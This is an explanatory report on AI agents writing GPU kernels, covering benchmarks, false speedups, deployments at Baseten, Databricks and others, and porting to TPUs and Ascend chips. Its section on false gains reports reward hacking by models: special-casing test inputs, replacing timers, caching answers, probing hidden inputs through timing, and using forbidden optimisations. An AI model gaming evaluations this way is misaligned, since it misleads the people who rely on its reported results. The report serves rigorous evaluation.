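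*KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026), an independent benchmark by the engineer Elliot Arledge, scores kernels against the chip's peak rate instead of a software baseline. It divides the rate a kernel achieves by peak arithmetic throughput for compute-bound tasks and by peak memory bandwidth for memory-bound ones, then takes the geometric mean over several input sizes. The example kernel would score 0.6 regardless of the software it was compared with. The published set has seven difficult tasks, including a mixture-of-experts layer and attention that reads its keys and values from scattered blocks of memory.

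Checking a speedup against a hardware limit doesn't guarantee that the kernel did the right work. Arledge warns that two tasks have weak tests. In one, the model should write a softmax that corrects for rounding errors as it adds. Leaving out the correction roughly doubles the speed, and the kernel still passes because the test inputs never contain the extreme values that would expose the omission.

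### How a gain can be false

Some false speedups are ordinary measurement errors. Others are reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines as improving an easy-to-evaluate proxy without improving the true objective. Reward hacking doesn't require intent to cheat. A search keeps whatever scores well, so if one candidate in several hundred exploits a weak test, the search will build on it.

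Narrow test inputs have produced some of the largest false speedups. KernelBench's standard test draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. The activation ReLU changes only negative numbers, which it replaces with zero, so it leaves these inputs unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that checked for the test's input size and returned the input unchanged, which passed with a speedup of 374×. Their own tests also multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and this kernel fails on the negative numbers.

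Some tasks have the same answer for every input, so a kernel can return that answer without computing anything. For example, the fractions that softmax produces always add up to one, so their mean depends only on how many there are. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identified tasks of this kind in KernelBench. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 tasks for this and other faults, according to the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update that repaired many of the faulty tasks.

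The harness can also expose the correct output to the kernel being tested. KernelBench originally ran the reference program first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory with that output still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a kernel-writing model of the same name, fixed the problem by running the new kernel first.

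Conventional tests that use one fixed input size miss a different kind of error. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical model mistakes of this kind in nine kernels and mixed them with 15 correct ones. Tests that varied the inputs caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Because Sarkar planted the errors, the experiment doesn't measure how often models make them.

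A kernel may also be correct at every size but fast only at the ones the search used. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) tested 53 apparent speedups on a configuration that the search had not timed, and 16 (30%) disappeared. One kernel was 8.14 times as fast as its starting version in the search but 10% slower than that version on the new configuration. Specialisation is legitimate if the user will only run those sizes, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately allow it, but it is misleading to claim the resulting speedup for the operation in general.

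Lower precision is similarly ambiguous. A kernel that rounds 32-bit numbers to 16 bits runs faster, and many models tolerate the rounding. Most of KernelPro's sudden gain on one KernelBench task came from this change. But if the baseline uses 32 bits, the speedup reflects both better code and an easier computation. SOL-ExecBench accepts lower precision only if the results stay within tight tolerances.

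Timing errors are most serious for small tasks. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, which can be longer than the computation. If the launch takes 5 µs and two kernels compute for 1 µs and 3 µs, the measured times are 6 µs and 8 µs, so a 3× difference in computation appears as 1.33×. Merging several launches into one can also look like a large gain, but the gain disappears on realistic inputs. The Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged many KernelBench tasks for this reason, and the running time of its ReLU task rose from 0.013 ms to almost 7 ms.

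Clock speeds, temperature and data left in the cache also affect running times. Lin and colleagues fix the GPU's clock speed, clear its cache before every run and average three trials of 50 runs each. Without these controls, many measured speedups may be noise. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-evaluation of four code-optimisation benchmarks in which only 6.11% of the supposedly faster programs were significantly faster over 30 runs.

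In SOL-ExecBench, some agents manipulated the measurement by replacing timing functions, moving work to where the timer didn't record it, or saving the answer during the correctness check and returning it during the timed runs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known false result came from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup. On 20 February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and improved them by evolutionary search. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100×. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× and gains of at least 50× on some operations.

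The paper's own figures were less impressive than the announcement. The 1.52× speedup covered only the 186 successful tasks, and the median for all 250 was 1.34×. On whole networks, the median kernel ran at 0.92× the speed of code from PyTorch's compiler.

After Sakana published its kernels, outsiders began to test them. One user found a threefold slowdown, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. By 24 February, the newsletter Import AI (2025) had reported that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. A flaw in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the correctness check.

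Sakana then issued a correction, which the technology site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologized to readers for its oversight and acknowledged that its system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had closed many of the loopholes and would revise the paper and its results.

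Seven months later, the company published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13× on KernelBench's first two levels, but 1.49× when tasks with known flaws were excluded. Some of the cheating kernels had shown speedups of 50× to 120×. These averages show how much the flawed tasks inflated the newer system's result, but they don't directly correct the original 1.52×, which was the median of an older system's successes.

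The new benchmark tests kernels with several input sizes and starting weights, and covers the backward pass of training as well as the forward pass. The system's largest speedup over PyTorch on this benchmark was about 2.5×. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal specifications for kernels, attributes the original failure to the lack of tests on unseen sizes. A kernel offered as an implementation of an operation is implicitly expected to work on all inputs to that operation, but the evaluation had checked only a few.

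### Hidden inputs and audits

Benchmark designers now assume that an agent will look for loopholes. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, specifies that only work performed by the submitted kernel itself earns credit. Otherwise, an agent could pass the task to an existing library kernel, and the resulting speed would be real but would not measure the agent's ability to write kernels.

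HPCAgent-Bench, from ETH Zurich, goes furthest in hiding the test from the agent. Its 722 tasks range from small loops to scientific programs and neural networks, on ordinary processors as well as GPUs. During the search, the agent can ask an external judge to time a candidate, but the judge returns only the speedup. For the final grade, the judge draws inputs from a second secret source. It records a speedup of 1×, meaning no improvement, unless a statistical test supports the measured speedup.

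When Budanaz and colleagues used fixed inputs, one agent's program reused its previous result and scored a speedup of 5,309×. On new inputs, its speedup was 20×. Another agent tried to discover the hidden inputs by making its program pause for a time that depended on them, so that it could work out their values from the reported speedup. It gained nothing, because the final grade used different inputs.

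Several groups have published how many results their checks caught:

| Source | Results checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | About 4,060 agent submissions | Rejected 589 (14.5%), including 259 for lowered precision |
| *Gaming Without an Attacker* | 53 apparent speedups | 16 (30%) disappeared on a new configuration |
| Zhang and colleagues | 453 kernels that had passed stricter tests and beaten PyTorch | 4 (0.9%) exploited the test |
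| Budanaz and colleagues | 10,633 graded submissions | Flagged 54 (0.5%) for manual inspection |

These rates measure different things. Lin and colleagues count lowered precision as an exploit, while Zhang and colleagues audited only kernels that had passed earlier filters. In that audit, two language models read each kernel's code and people reviewed the six that both models had flagged, so the audit would have missed any exploit that only one model noticed. A low rate can also mean that the defences work, because an agent that gains nothing from exploits during the search has less reason to submit them.

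Arledge also relies on audits. In a funding request on Manifund, *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, Arledge describes publishing every agent's full transcript and disqualifying several impressive results before they reached the leaderboard.

A valid speedup can still be credited to the wrong cause, because a new system often combines a new model with a new harness and new tools. HPCAgent-Bench changes one of these at a time and compares the results on the same tasks. Only six of 48 such comparisons showed a significant change in speed. No alternative harness produced significantly faster programs than Anthropic's Claude Code, and one, OpenHands, made one model's runs cost 2.2 times as much. Removing timing feedback had a larger effect. Agents that couldn't time their candidates produced programs that ran at 0.88 times the speed of those from agents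 that could.

The comparisons can detect only large effects because results vary widely between identical runs. In 20 runs with the same model and settings, speedups on one text-search task ranged from 0.51× to 100×. With one run on each of 40 tasks, Budanaz and colleagues could reliably detect only differences in speed of at least about 1.3 to 2 times. Smaller gaps between two published systems may therefore be due to chance if each system was run only once. The comparisons cover three open-weight models, and proprietary ones may respond differently.

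### Checking a claimed speedup

A reader can check much of this without running the kernel:

- Look for the baseline's name, version, precision and hardware. A gain over naive code matters little if a vendor library already does the job. The devices may differ too: HPCAgent-Bench reports its GPU speedups relative to a program on an ordinary processor.
- Compare the running time with the chip's limit. In the Scaling Intelligence Lab's example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 137 billion operations, so an H100 needs at least 0.138 ms. Kundu and colleagues' 0.18 ms for that task is plausible, whereas 0.1 ms would point to an error.
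- Be suspicious of running times of a few microseconds, where launch overhead can dominate.
- Find out whether the tests used values and sizes that the agent had not seen, and whether someone read the code of the fastest kernels. Published code helps, as the Sakana case showed.
- Check which results went into the average. It may leave out failures, or count only the best of hundreds of candidates.
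- Look at memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had a higher peak memory use than PyTorch's, which could make them unusable in a large model.
- Ask how much of the program the kernel accounts for. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the kinds of kernel on which models do well in benchmarks take up 58.2% of the running time of a recommendation model, but at most 16.8% of a transformer's. Even if those kernels took no time at all, the transformer would run only 1.2 times as fast.

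## Which kinds of kernel work are now routine?

A benchmark result shows that a model has managed a task under test conditions. A kind of kernel work can reasonably count as routine when four more things are true:

- Several independent teams do it.
- They use models that anyone can buy access to or download.
- It costs little: about a day of searching on a few chips at most, and model fees well below an engineer's pay for the same job.
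- The kernels pass checks and then go into use, in a product or in a library that other people run.

Four of the nine kinds of work below pass all four tests.

| Kind of work | Several teams | Available models | Low cost | In use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating PyTorch operations into Triton or CUDA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine |
| Fusing elementwise and normalisation steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine |
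| Tuning tile sizes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine |
| Specialising for fixed shapes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine |
| Quantised matrix multiplication | Few | Unclear | Unclear | Only the steps around it | Partly routine |
| Attention | Yes | Yes | Not at expert level | Not shown | Exceptional at expert level |
| Mixture-of-experts kernels | Few | Yes | Unclear | Not shown | Not yet routine |
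| Backward passes for training | Few | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, at LinkedIn | Partly routine |
| Kernels that span several chips | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not routine |

Some companies that use generated kernels don't say which models wrote them, so the "available models" column is based partly on other teams' results. The routine work is mostly on the operations around matrix multiplication and attention. Those two are the heaviest computations in a language model, and specialists have already written excellent kernels for them.

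### Translating and fusing operations

Translation means rewriting a PyTorch operation as a kernel that gives the same results. Models have almost solved this on the KernelBench benchmark. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, an open system of cooperating agents, produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. A later version that also uses hardware measurements averaged a 1.56× speedup over PyTorch's compiler with default settings on the 100 tasks that consist of a single operation.

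General-purpose models do equally well if they get enough attempts. *Kernel-Smith*, a paper from March 2026, put several models through 40 rounds of evolutionary search per task. The Claude Opus 4.6 scores below come from Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench Level 1 (Easy)* and the site's pages for levels 2 and 3.

| KernelBench level | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
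| 1, single operations | 100% | 70% | 2.14× |
| 2, sequences to fuse | 100% | 99% | 5.83× |
| 3, whole networks | 98% | 62% | 2.02× |

The correctness figures are better evidence than the speedups, which are measured against uncompiled PyTorch. GPT-5.5's lead over that baseline on level 2 disappeared when Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32.

*Kernel-Smith* also trains its own model for this kind of search, and reports an average speedup of 3.70×. That number is the mean of three very different results: 2.30× on single operations, 7.77× on fused sequences and 1.02× on whole networks. The maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs that run language models for users, have accepted some of its kernels into their code, which is more direct evidence of usefulness.

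LinkedIn uses agents to extend Liger Kernel, its open-source collection of Triton kernels for training. One workflow writes new kernels, one connects them to models, and one speeds up existing kernels. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), the new kernels had speedups of 1.9 to 3.2×, and the connections to models needed only human review. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system Meta built for its recommendation models, which use hundreds of preprocessing and model operations that lacked kernels on some of its chips. Meta reports that development time fell from weeks to hours, with speedups of up to 17×.

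Fusion, or merging kernels, has the clearest record in production. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers, describes several examples in *Agentic kernels in production*. In two image generators, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, a normalisation kernel wrote a large 16-bit array to memory, and the next kernel read it back to convert it to a smaller format. Baseten's agents merged the two kernels, which cut image generation time by 4.3% on Qwen-Image and 0.7% on FLUX.2.

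The agents also noticed that the models computed queries, keys and values in three separate multiplications of the same input. They combined these into one multiplication and put the small steps that followed into a single Triton kernel. In the 8-bit versions of the models, this saved another 15.8% on Qwen-Image and 1.3% on FLUX.2.

Together, the changes cut the time for one step of image generation by 42.3% on Qwen-Image, from 245.6 ms to 141.8 ms, and by 15.2% on FLUX.2. These are Baseten's own measurements, and part of the gain came from removing waste. For instance, a fused kernel was already available for FLUX.2, but a check in the Python code rejected the layout of its data and sent it to a slower path. On language models, where experts had left less waste, Baseten reports at most 5.5% more tokens per second.

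### Failures on KernelBenchX

Wang and colleagues found far more failures with KernelBenchX. All five methods they tested failed on 72% of the fusion tasks, or about 43 of 60. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the methods got right, and omits the fifth, a weak model that solved none.

| Category | Tasks | Mean of four methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 36 | 40% | 50% |
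| Activations | 10 | 33% | 50% |
| Normalisation | 5 | 30% | 60% |
| Matrix multiplication | 10 | 15% | 40% |
| Fusion | 60 | 11% | 23% |
| Quantisation | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The kind of task explained almost three times as much of the variation in correctness as the choice of method. Tasks in which each output depends on one input were the easiest. For example, three methods produced correct kernels for the logit function, with speedups of about 3.35×.

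Fusion failed more often because steps that are correct separately can give a wrong result when combined. One task asked for the mean of the exponentials of a list. Suppose the list has 1,000 numbers and the kernel reads them in blocks of 256. The last block then has 24 empty places, which GEAK's kernel filled with zeros. Zeros don't change an ordinary sum, but this kernel took the exponential of every value before adding them up. Since e⁰ is 1, the total would be 24 too high.

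Even the correct kernels gave little benefit. Their median speedup was 1.0008×, and 46.6% of them were slower than PyTorch.

Several differences help explain why Opus 4.6 solved every fusion task on KernelBench while the methods on KernelBenchX solved so few. Opus had 40 rounds of search per task, whereas a Claude model of unspecified version had one attempt on KernelBenchX and solved 10% of the fusion tasks. KernelBench also lets a model leave a difficult operation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch and rewrite only the small steps after it. KernelBenchX tests are stricter because they include occasional extreme values and require the exact number format.

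The same system can perform very differently depending on the setup. KernelAgent solved all of KernelBench when its developers ran it, but only 10.8% of KernelBenchX when Wang and colleagues did. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, bypassed the fusion component and limited the system to three parallel workers with up to five rounds of corrections each. The benchmarks' tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the lower score. Fusion is routine for a team with a strong model, a good harness and many attempts, but not for someone who asks a model once and uses the answer.

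Translation has a similar limit. In *RealisticTritonBench*, which takes its tasks from real AI frameworks, 11 tasks required models to write a Triton kernel without an existing one to work from. On average, models succeeded on 5.5% of these tasks, and only 20% of their kernels passed all the unit tests. Models did much better when they had an existing Triton kernel to improve or extend. Companies that use generated kernels usually combine the model with reference code, examples and tests, which probably explains much of why their results are better.

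### Tile sizes and fixed shapes

Tuning tile sizes is the easiest kernel work to automate because the options are a short list of numbers, and a program can compile and time each one. Automatic tuners such as Helion's did this without a language model. An agent can also rewrite the surrounding code when a better tile size needs a different memory layout, as KernelPro did in the last step of its mixture-of-experts run. AMD's *GEAK v4* does this tuning inside a running model server and checks the result there.

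A further step is to specialise a kernel for fixed shapes. A language model's design fixes some dimensions of its matrix multiplications, and the number of tokens in a request determines another. A library kernel has to handle every combination of sizes, whereas a specialised kernel can assume one and omit the code for the rest. Until recently, few companies could afford to have an engineer write a kernel for each combination.

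Databricks, a data and AI company, built a system called Proteus to do this. Li, Khudia and Jin report in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* that Proteus's kernels for the model Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

The detailed Proteus example has smaller gains. The kernel updates the running state of a linear-attention layer each time the model writes a token, and the original took 0.025 ms. Proteus first wrote a correct but slower version, then searched for a faster one separately for each input shape. It reached a speedup of 1.5× for a single request and 1.6× for a batch of four. The best kernel for the batch of four is safe only for that layout, so a server needs other kernels for other layouts.

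Baseten also tuned kernels for the shapes its customers' models use. One of these kernels, which combines an activation with conversion to 4-bit numbers, ran about 1.4 times as fast as the fused kernel it replaced.

### Checks before deployment

Databricks found that checking kernels was harder than writing them. Li and colleagues describe one candidate that reused compiled code from an earlier attempt and so appeared to take less time than a fair rebuild would. Another bundled many kernel launches into one, while the baseline made each launch separately. A third was fast on the sizes in the visible tests but slow on others.

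They now time both kernels the same way, with more than one timer when the result is in doubt. They also clear leftover compiled code, keep some tests hidden, and time each winning kernel again before the search builds on it. An automatic check flags speedups that the chip's bandwidth and arithmetic rate make impossible. These tests have to run on real GPUs, one kernel at a time, so they limit the speed of the whole system.

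Li and colleagues do not report a speedup for the whole model, and they still consider a production-ready harness a hard problem. Their work is strong evidence that shape-specific kernels are easy to generate, but weaker evidence that these kernels already serve customers' requests.

Together AI, which also runs models for customers, launched the Together Compiler on 4 November 2026. Its agents test hundreds of candidate kernels in a run. An engineer must approve every change before it goes into production, according to *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026). The company requires this approval however well the agents do in testing, because a faulty kernel can take down a service. It has not published details of how its engineers review the code.

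Together AI's own benchmarks showed up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. Cross gives no baseline for this figure and notes that no independent test has confirmed it. Together AI also aims to cut the time it takes to optimise a new model from weeks to one night. Customers can use the self-optimising features only in a beta programme for dedicated deployments.

Baseten describes automatic correctness checks and tests of the whole model, but no comparable approval step. The whole-model tests matter because a faster kernel can make the model slower overall by interfering with other parts of the server, such as the system that bundles kernel launches.

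### Quantised matrix multiplication

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, usually eight or four, with a scale that converts them back. With a scale of 0.05, for example, a kernel stores 1.23 as the integer 25, which stands for 1.25. It can then multiply small integers quickly and apply the scales afterwards. The result is slightly inexact by design, so the kernel has to round at the right moment and apply each scale to the right part of the matrix.

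All five methods tested on KernelBenchX failed at quantisation. None of their 30 attempts was correct, across five tasks with 8-bit numbers and one with 4-bit weights. Excluding the weakest model's kernels, about 42% compiled and ran but gave results outside the permitted error, so code that didn't run explains only part of the failure. The rules banned ready-made quantisation functions, which a programmer could normally use.

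Baseten's agents have sped up quantised models in production by changing the steps around the 8-bit matrix multiplication, which the DeepGEMM library still performs. Two image models, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, kept converting the scales of fixed weights into the format DeepGEMM requires. The agents moved this conversion to model loading and made earlier kernels write their own scales in that format. The outputs stayed identical to the last bit, and latency fell by 7.3% on Qwen-Image and 6.1% on FLUX.2.

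Agents can match vendor kernels for ordinary 16-bit multiplication. Kundu and colleagues' eight-hour run did so, though with a detailed playbook from human experts. Several teams would need to get comparable results for quantised multiplication before the whole job could count as routine.

### Attention

The strongest result on attention comes from NVIDIA's AVO, the coding agent that improved on FlashAttention-4 in a seven-day run. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercially available model, in an agent that NVIDIA had built for ordinary software work. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. When it got stuck, a supervising process reviewed its history and suggested new directions.

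The size of the gain depended on the kind of attention:

| Test on a B200 | Gain over NVIDIA's cuDNN | Gain over FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention, where tokens see only earlier ones | 0.4 to 3.5% | 5.0 to 10.5% |
| Full attention, longer texts | 1.8 to 2.4% | Not given as a range |
| Full attention, shorter texts | Within measurement noise | Within measurement noise |

These gains are small, but both baselines took experts months of work. The test's main weakness is that Chen and colleagues searched and scored on the same configurations. These all used 16-bit numbers and one attention-head size, and covered only the forward pass on a complete text.

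A second experiment suggests that the improvements extend beyond those configurations. The agent took about 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several queries share the same keys and values. The new kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

Improving on the best attention kernels is still rare. NVIDIA's search took a week and drew on FlashAttention-4's source code. Chen and colleagues report benchmark results but no deployment. Other searches have done much worse on attention, including Kernel Forge's on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

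Optimising newer kinds of attention is closer to routine because experts have spent less time on them. Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention design in Databricks' example, keeps a running state of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. AVO's kernel for it ran up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in Flash Linear Attention, an expert-written library.

A University of Washington team has done similar work with ordinary tools. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entries in a contest with 245 submissions. The team used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and no human wrote or edited any of the kernel code. Their autonomous agent took first place for Gated DeltaNet kernels and third for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of the others.

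Another entry, which placed second for Gated DeltaNet, had a little human guidance. The researchers gave one-sentence suggestions, such as using the matrix units or checking for memory conflicts, and the agent did the diagnosis, editing and measurement. In both modes, the agent first wrote a correct kernel in Triton and then moved it to CUDA for tuning. Kamahori and colleagues call the contest one data point. The contest gives no cost figures and did not require anyone to deploy the winning kernels, but the winners used products that any developer can buy.

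### Mixture of experts, training and several chips

Mixture-of-experts kernels are hard to tune and test because their loads are uneven. A kernel that is fast when the experts have equal loads can be slow when one expert receives most of the tokens. KernelPro's 1.23× speedup over a human expert's Triton kernel shows that an agent can do this work. But one strong result from Amazon does not make it routine, and Gai and colleagues report no deployment.

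That kernel is also part of the backward pass, but most benchmark results cover only the forward pass. Errors in the backward pass can be harder to notice, because a model with slightly wrong weight updates may still train, just less well.

The best evidence of practical use in training comes from LinkedIn, which reports that agent-written kernels and PyTorch's compiler together cut GPU hours by 64.7% on some training jobs. ZenML's account doesn't separate the two contributions, so the kernels' share could be much smaller.

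None of the deployments or contest results above includes a communication kernel, which exchanges data between chips. Such kernels are hard to optimise by trial and error because each timing needs several connected chips and depends on the network and on how evenly the chips share the work. A missing wait instruction may also cause a wrong answer only occasionally, so a faulty candidate can pass several tests.

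### Anthropic's kernel task

Anthropic uses a kernel task to measure whether its models could speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports a best speedup of 431× for Mythos 5. The company estimates that an expert would need about one hour to reach 4×, eight hours to reach 200× and 40 hours to reach 300×.

| Model | Best speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× |
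| Claude Opus 4.6, standard scaffold | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold | 427× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× |

The scaffold (the tools and prompts around the model) made more difference to Opus 4.6 than the choice of model did among the last three rows. Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners, but Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, also passed the 40-hour mark.

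Anthropic has published very little about the task. The system card for Opus 4.6 describes it in one line, as a "performance engineering kernel optimization challenge". Anthropic doesn't identify the computation, the chip or the starting code, which is the baseline for all these speedups.

The starting code is almost certainly very slow, since an expert could make it four times as fast in an hour. Earlier versions of the test included two variants, "multicore" and "vec", that restricted the permitted optimisations. Their names suggest that the code could be sped up by spreading work over several cores and by processing several numbers per instruction, which tuned library code would already do.

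The later gains are also smaller in milliseconds than they look as ratios. If the original kernel took 1,000 ms, a 200× version would take 5 ms, a 300× version 3.3 ms and the Mythos 5 version 2.3 ms. Anthropic estimates that an expert would take 32 hours to get from 5 ms to 3.3 ms.

Anthropic dropped the restricted variants because models often used forbidden optimisations, which the automatic grader accepted. The Opus 4.5 system card attributes this to the scaffold, which repeatedly encouraged the model to look for further improvements. Opus 4.6 later used forbidden optimisations in two subtasks. The version in the table has no such restrictions, so its scores don't have this problem, but they are still the best of many attempts (30 per test for Opus 4.6).

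Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one task in the wider test suite, and Anthropic no longer treats the suite as evidence that its models lack dangerous research skills. The kernel result shows that models can speed up slow, self-contained code to a level that would take an expert a week to reach, but it doesn't show how the final kernel compares with a vendor's library.

### Large speedups and low hardware scores

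A kernel can be hundreds of times faster than its baseline and still run far below the hardware limit. For example, a 431× speedup would bring Anthropic's kernel to about 43% of that limit if the original ran at 0.1%, or about 22% if it ran at 0.05%.

*KernelBench-Hard* measures the share of a chip's theoretical peak that kernels reach. The site LLM Stats lists only one result, a low average of 28.8%. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported this score for its own M3 model, and LLM Stats has not verified it. Self-reported scores on this benchmark need some caution because, as Arledge notes, the benchmark's run logs have contradicted one AI lab's claims.

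A perfect score is not realistic, since FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of peak and large matrix multiplications usually reach only 80 to 85%. M3 therefore reached perhaps a third to two-fifths of what the best human-written kernels achieve on favourable tasks. The benchmark's tasks are less favourable and include quantised matrix multiplication, mixture of experts and attention, for which evidence of routine AI use is also weak.

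## Does the skill carry over to other chips and to chip design?

Most results so far come from NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that models are best at writing code for. On less familiar accelerators, a model's first attempt usually fails. Agents that can test their kernels and consult the chip's documentation now write correct ones for most standard operations, but those kernels are often slower than the chip maker's own. In chip design, AI has helped with particular steps, but feedback is too slow and expensive for the kind of search that works on kernels.

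### What changes on another chip

Skill with NVIDIA's GPUs carries over most easily to AMD's, which also run many threads in groups and are programmed in HIP, a language that closely resembles CUDA. Google's TPU works quite differently. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sequential machine with very wide registers and matrix units that work on 256 × 256 tiles. Programmers write its kernels in Pallas, a Python-based language, and plan which blocks of data to fetch into on-chip memory and in what order. On the TPU v6e's roofline, arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 560 operations per byte, compared with 295 on an H100, so a kernel has to reuse each byte almost twice as often to keep the chip busy.

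Huawei's Ascend processors leave even more to the programmer. According to *CANN Bench*, the company's kernel benchmark, the Ascend 910B2 has 24 groups of processing units. Each group has a matrix unit, vector hardware for other arithmetic and several separate engines that move data. These can all run at once, and the programmer has to keep them supplied and synchronised. Data moves at full speed only if each row's length is a multiple of 512 bytes. A row of 1,024 16-bit numbers meets that condition, but a row of 1,009 does not. Data movement sets the hardware limit in 63% of the benchmark's test cases, so details like this often decide a kernel's speed.

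The other difficulty is that models have seen much less code for these chips. Pallas appears in training data orders of magnitude less often than CUDA, and models often call Pallas functions that don't exist. Tschand and colleagues note that the best model on *MultiKernelBench* (2025) solved only 8.4 to 10.5% of the Pallas tasks at the first attempt, although Pallas kernels can be short. In that paper's comparison of kernels that add two lists of numbers, the Pallas version is shorter than those in CUDA and AscendC, Huawei's kernel language. *AscendCraft* (2026) describes a similar shortage of public code for Ascend.

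Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, measured the drop by giving the same KernelBench operations to the same models in both languages. Each model had four attempts per task:

| Model | Tasks | Correct in CUDA | Correct in AscendC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single operations | 92% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | Fused operations | 90% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Single operations | 50% | 8% |
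| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fused operations | 9% | 0% |

This comparison can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of AscendC's greater difficulty. An experiment on the TPU comes closer, because it changed only what the model could read. Tschand and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a summary of the hardware, a guide to the relevant Pallas functions, code examples and a list of rules. The share of correct kernels rose from 5.8% to 37.3%. Much of the initial failure therefore came from missing knowledge that a few documents could supply.

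Weaker tools make the remaining errors harder to fix. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on six platforms and examined the failures. On GPUs from Moore Threads, a Chinese company, the software repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On those from Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese maker, the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent can often work out what to change from a clear error message, but it learns little from a crash. The benchmark also uses a hardware profiler to catch cheating, but only on NVIDIA, because the other platforms had no equivalent tool.

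The same immaturity can make later gains larger, because a chip with few expert-written kernels has slow baselines and a model's poor first draft leaves much room for improvement. How much a search gains therefore depends heavily on how well someone had already tuned the operation, as results on AMD's chips show.

### AMD, Google, Amazon and Meta

Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, tested six combinations of agent and model on AMD's MI300X. Each had an hour per task, instructions to try up to three versions, and a guide to the chip. The agents started from working kernels and had to make them faster. Two of the combinations, both using Claude Opus 4.6, reached these speedups:

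| Starting code | Claude Code, mean (median) | GEAKv3, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary HIP kernels | 6.08× (3.05×) | 9.04× (3.03×) |
| 20 Triton kernels | 1.95× (1.04×) | 2.75× (1.31×) |
| 4 kernels from AMD's rocPRIM library | 1.15× (1.11×) | 1.20× (1.17×) |

All six combinations produced correct kernels for every HIP task, so correctness is no longer the main obstacle on AMD. The gains are smaller when the starting code is better. rocPRIM, a library of operations such as sorting and searching, is already well tuned, and neither agent sped it up by more than 20% on average. GEAKv3, AMD's own specialised agent, leads on the HIP tasks because of a few very large speedups, and the two agents' median speedups are almost the same. With only 44 tasks, the test is too small to rank the agents reliably.

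An agent's ability to test its work matters much more on the TPU. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that plans, writes and repairs a kernel, tunes its tile sizes and profiles it. They ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 50 JAXBench tasks, which come from production language models and KernelBench, and compared its kernels with code from XLA, the TPU's standard compiler.

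| Method | Correct | Faster than XLA | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 separate attempts | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1.08× |
| One agent, five rounds (median of five runs) | 48 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 1.39× |
| Best of five agents in parallel | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 1.62× |

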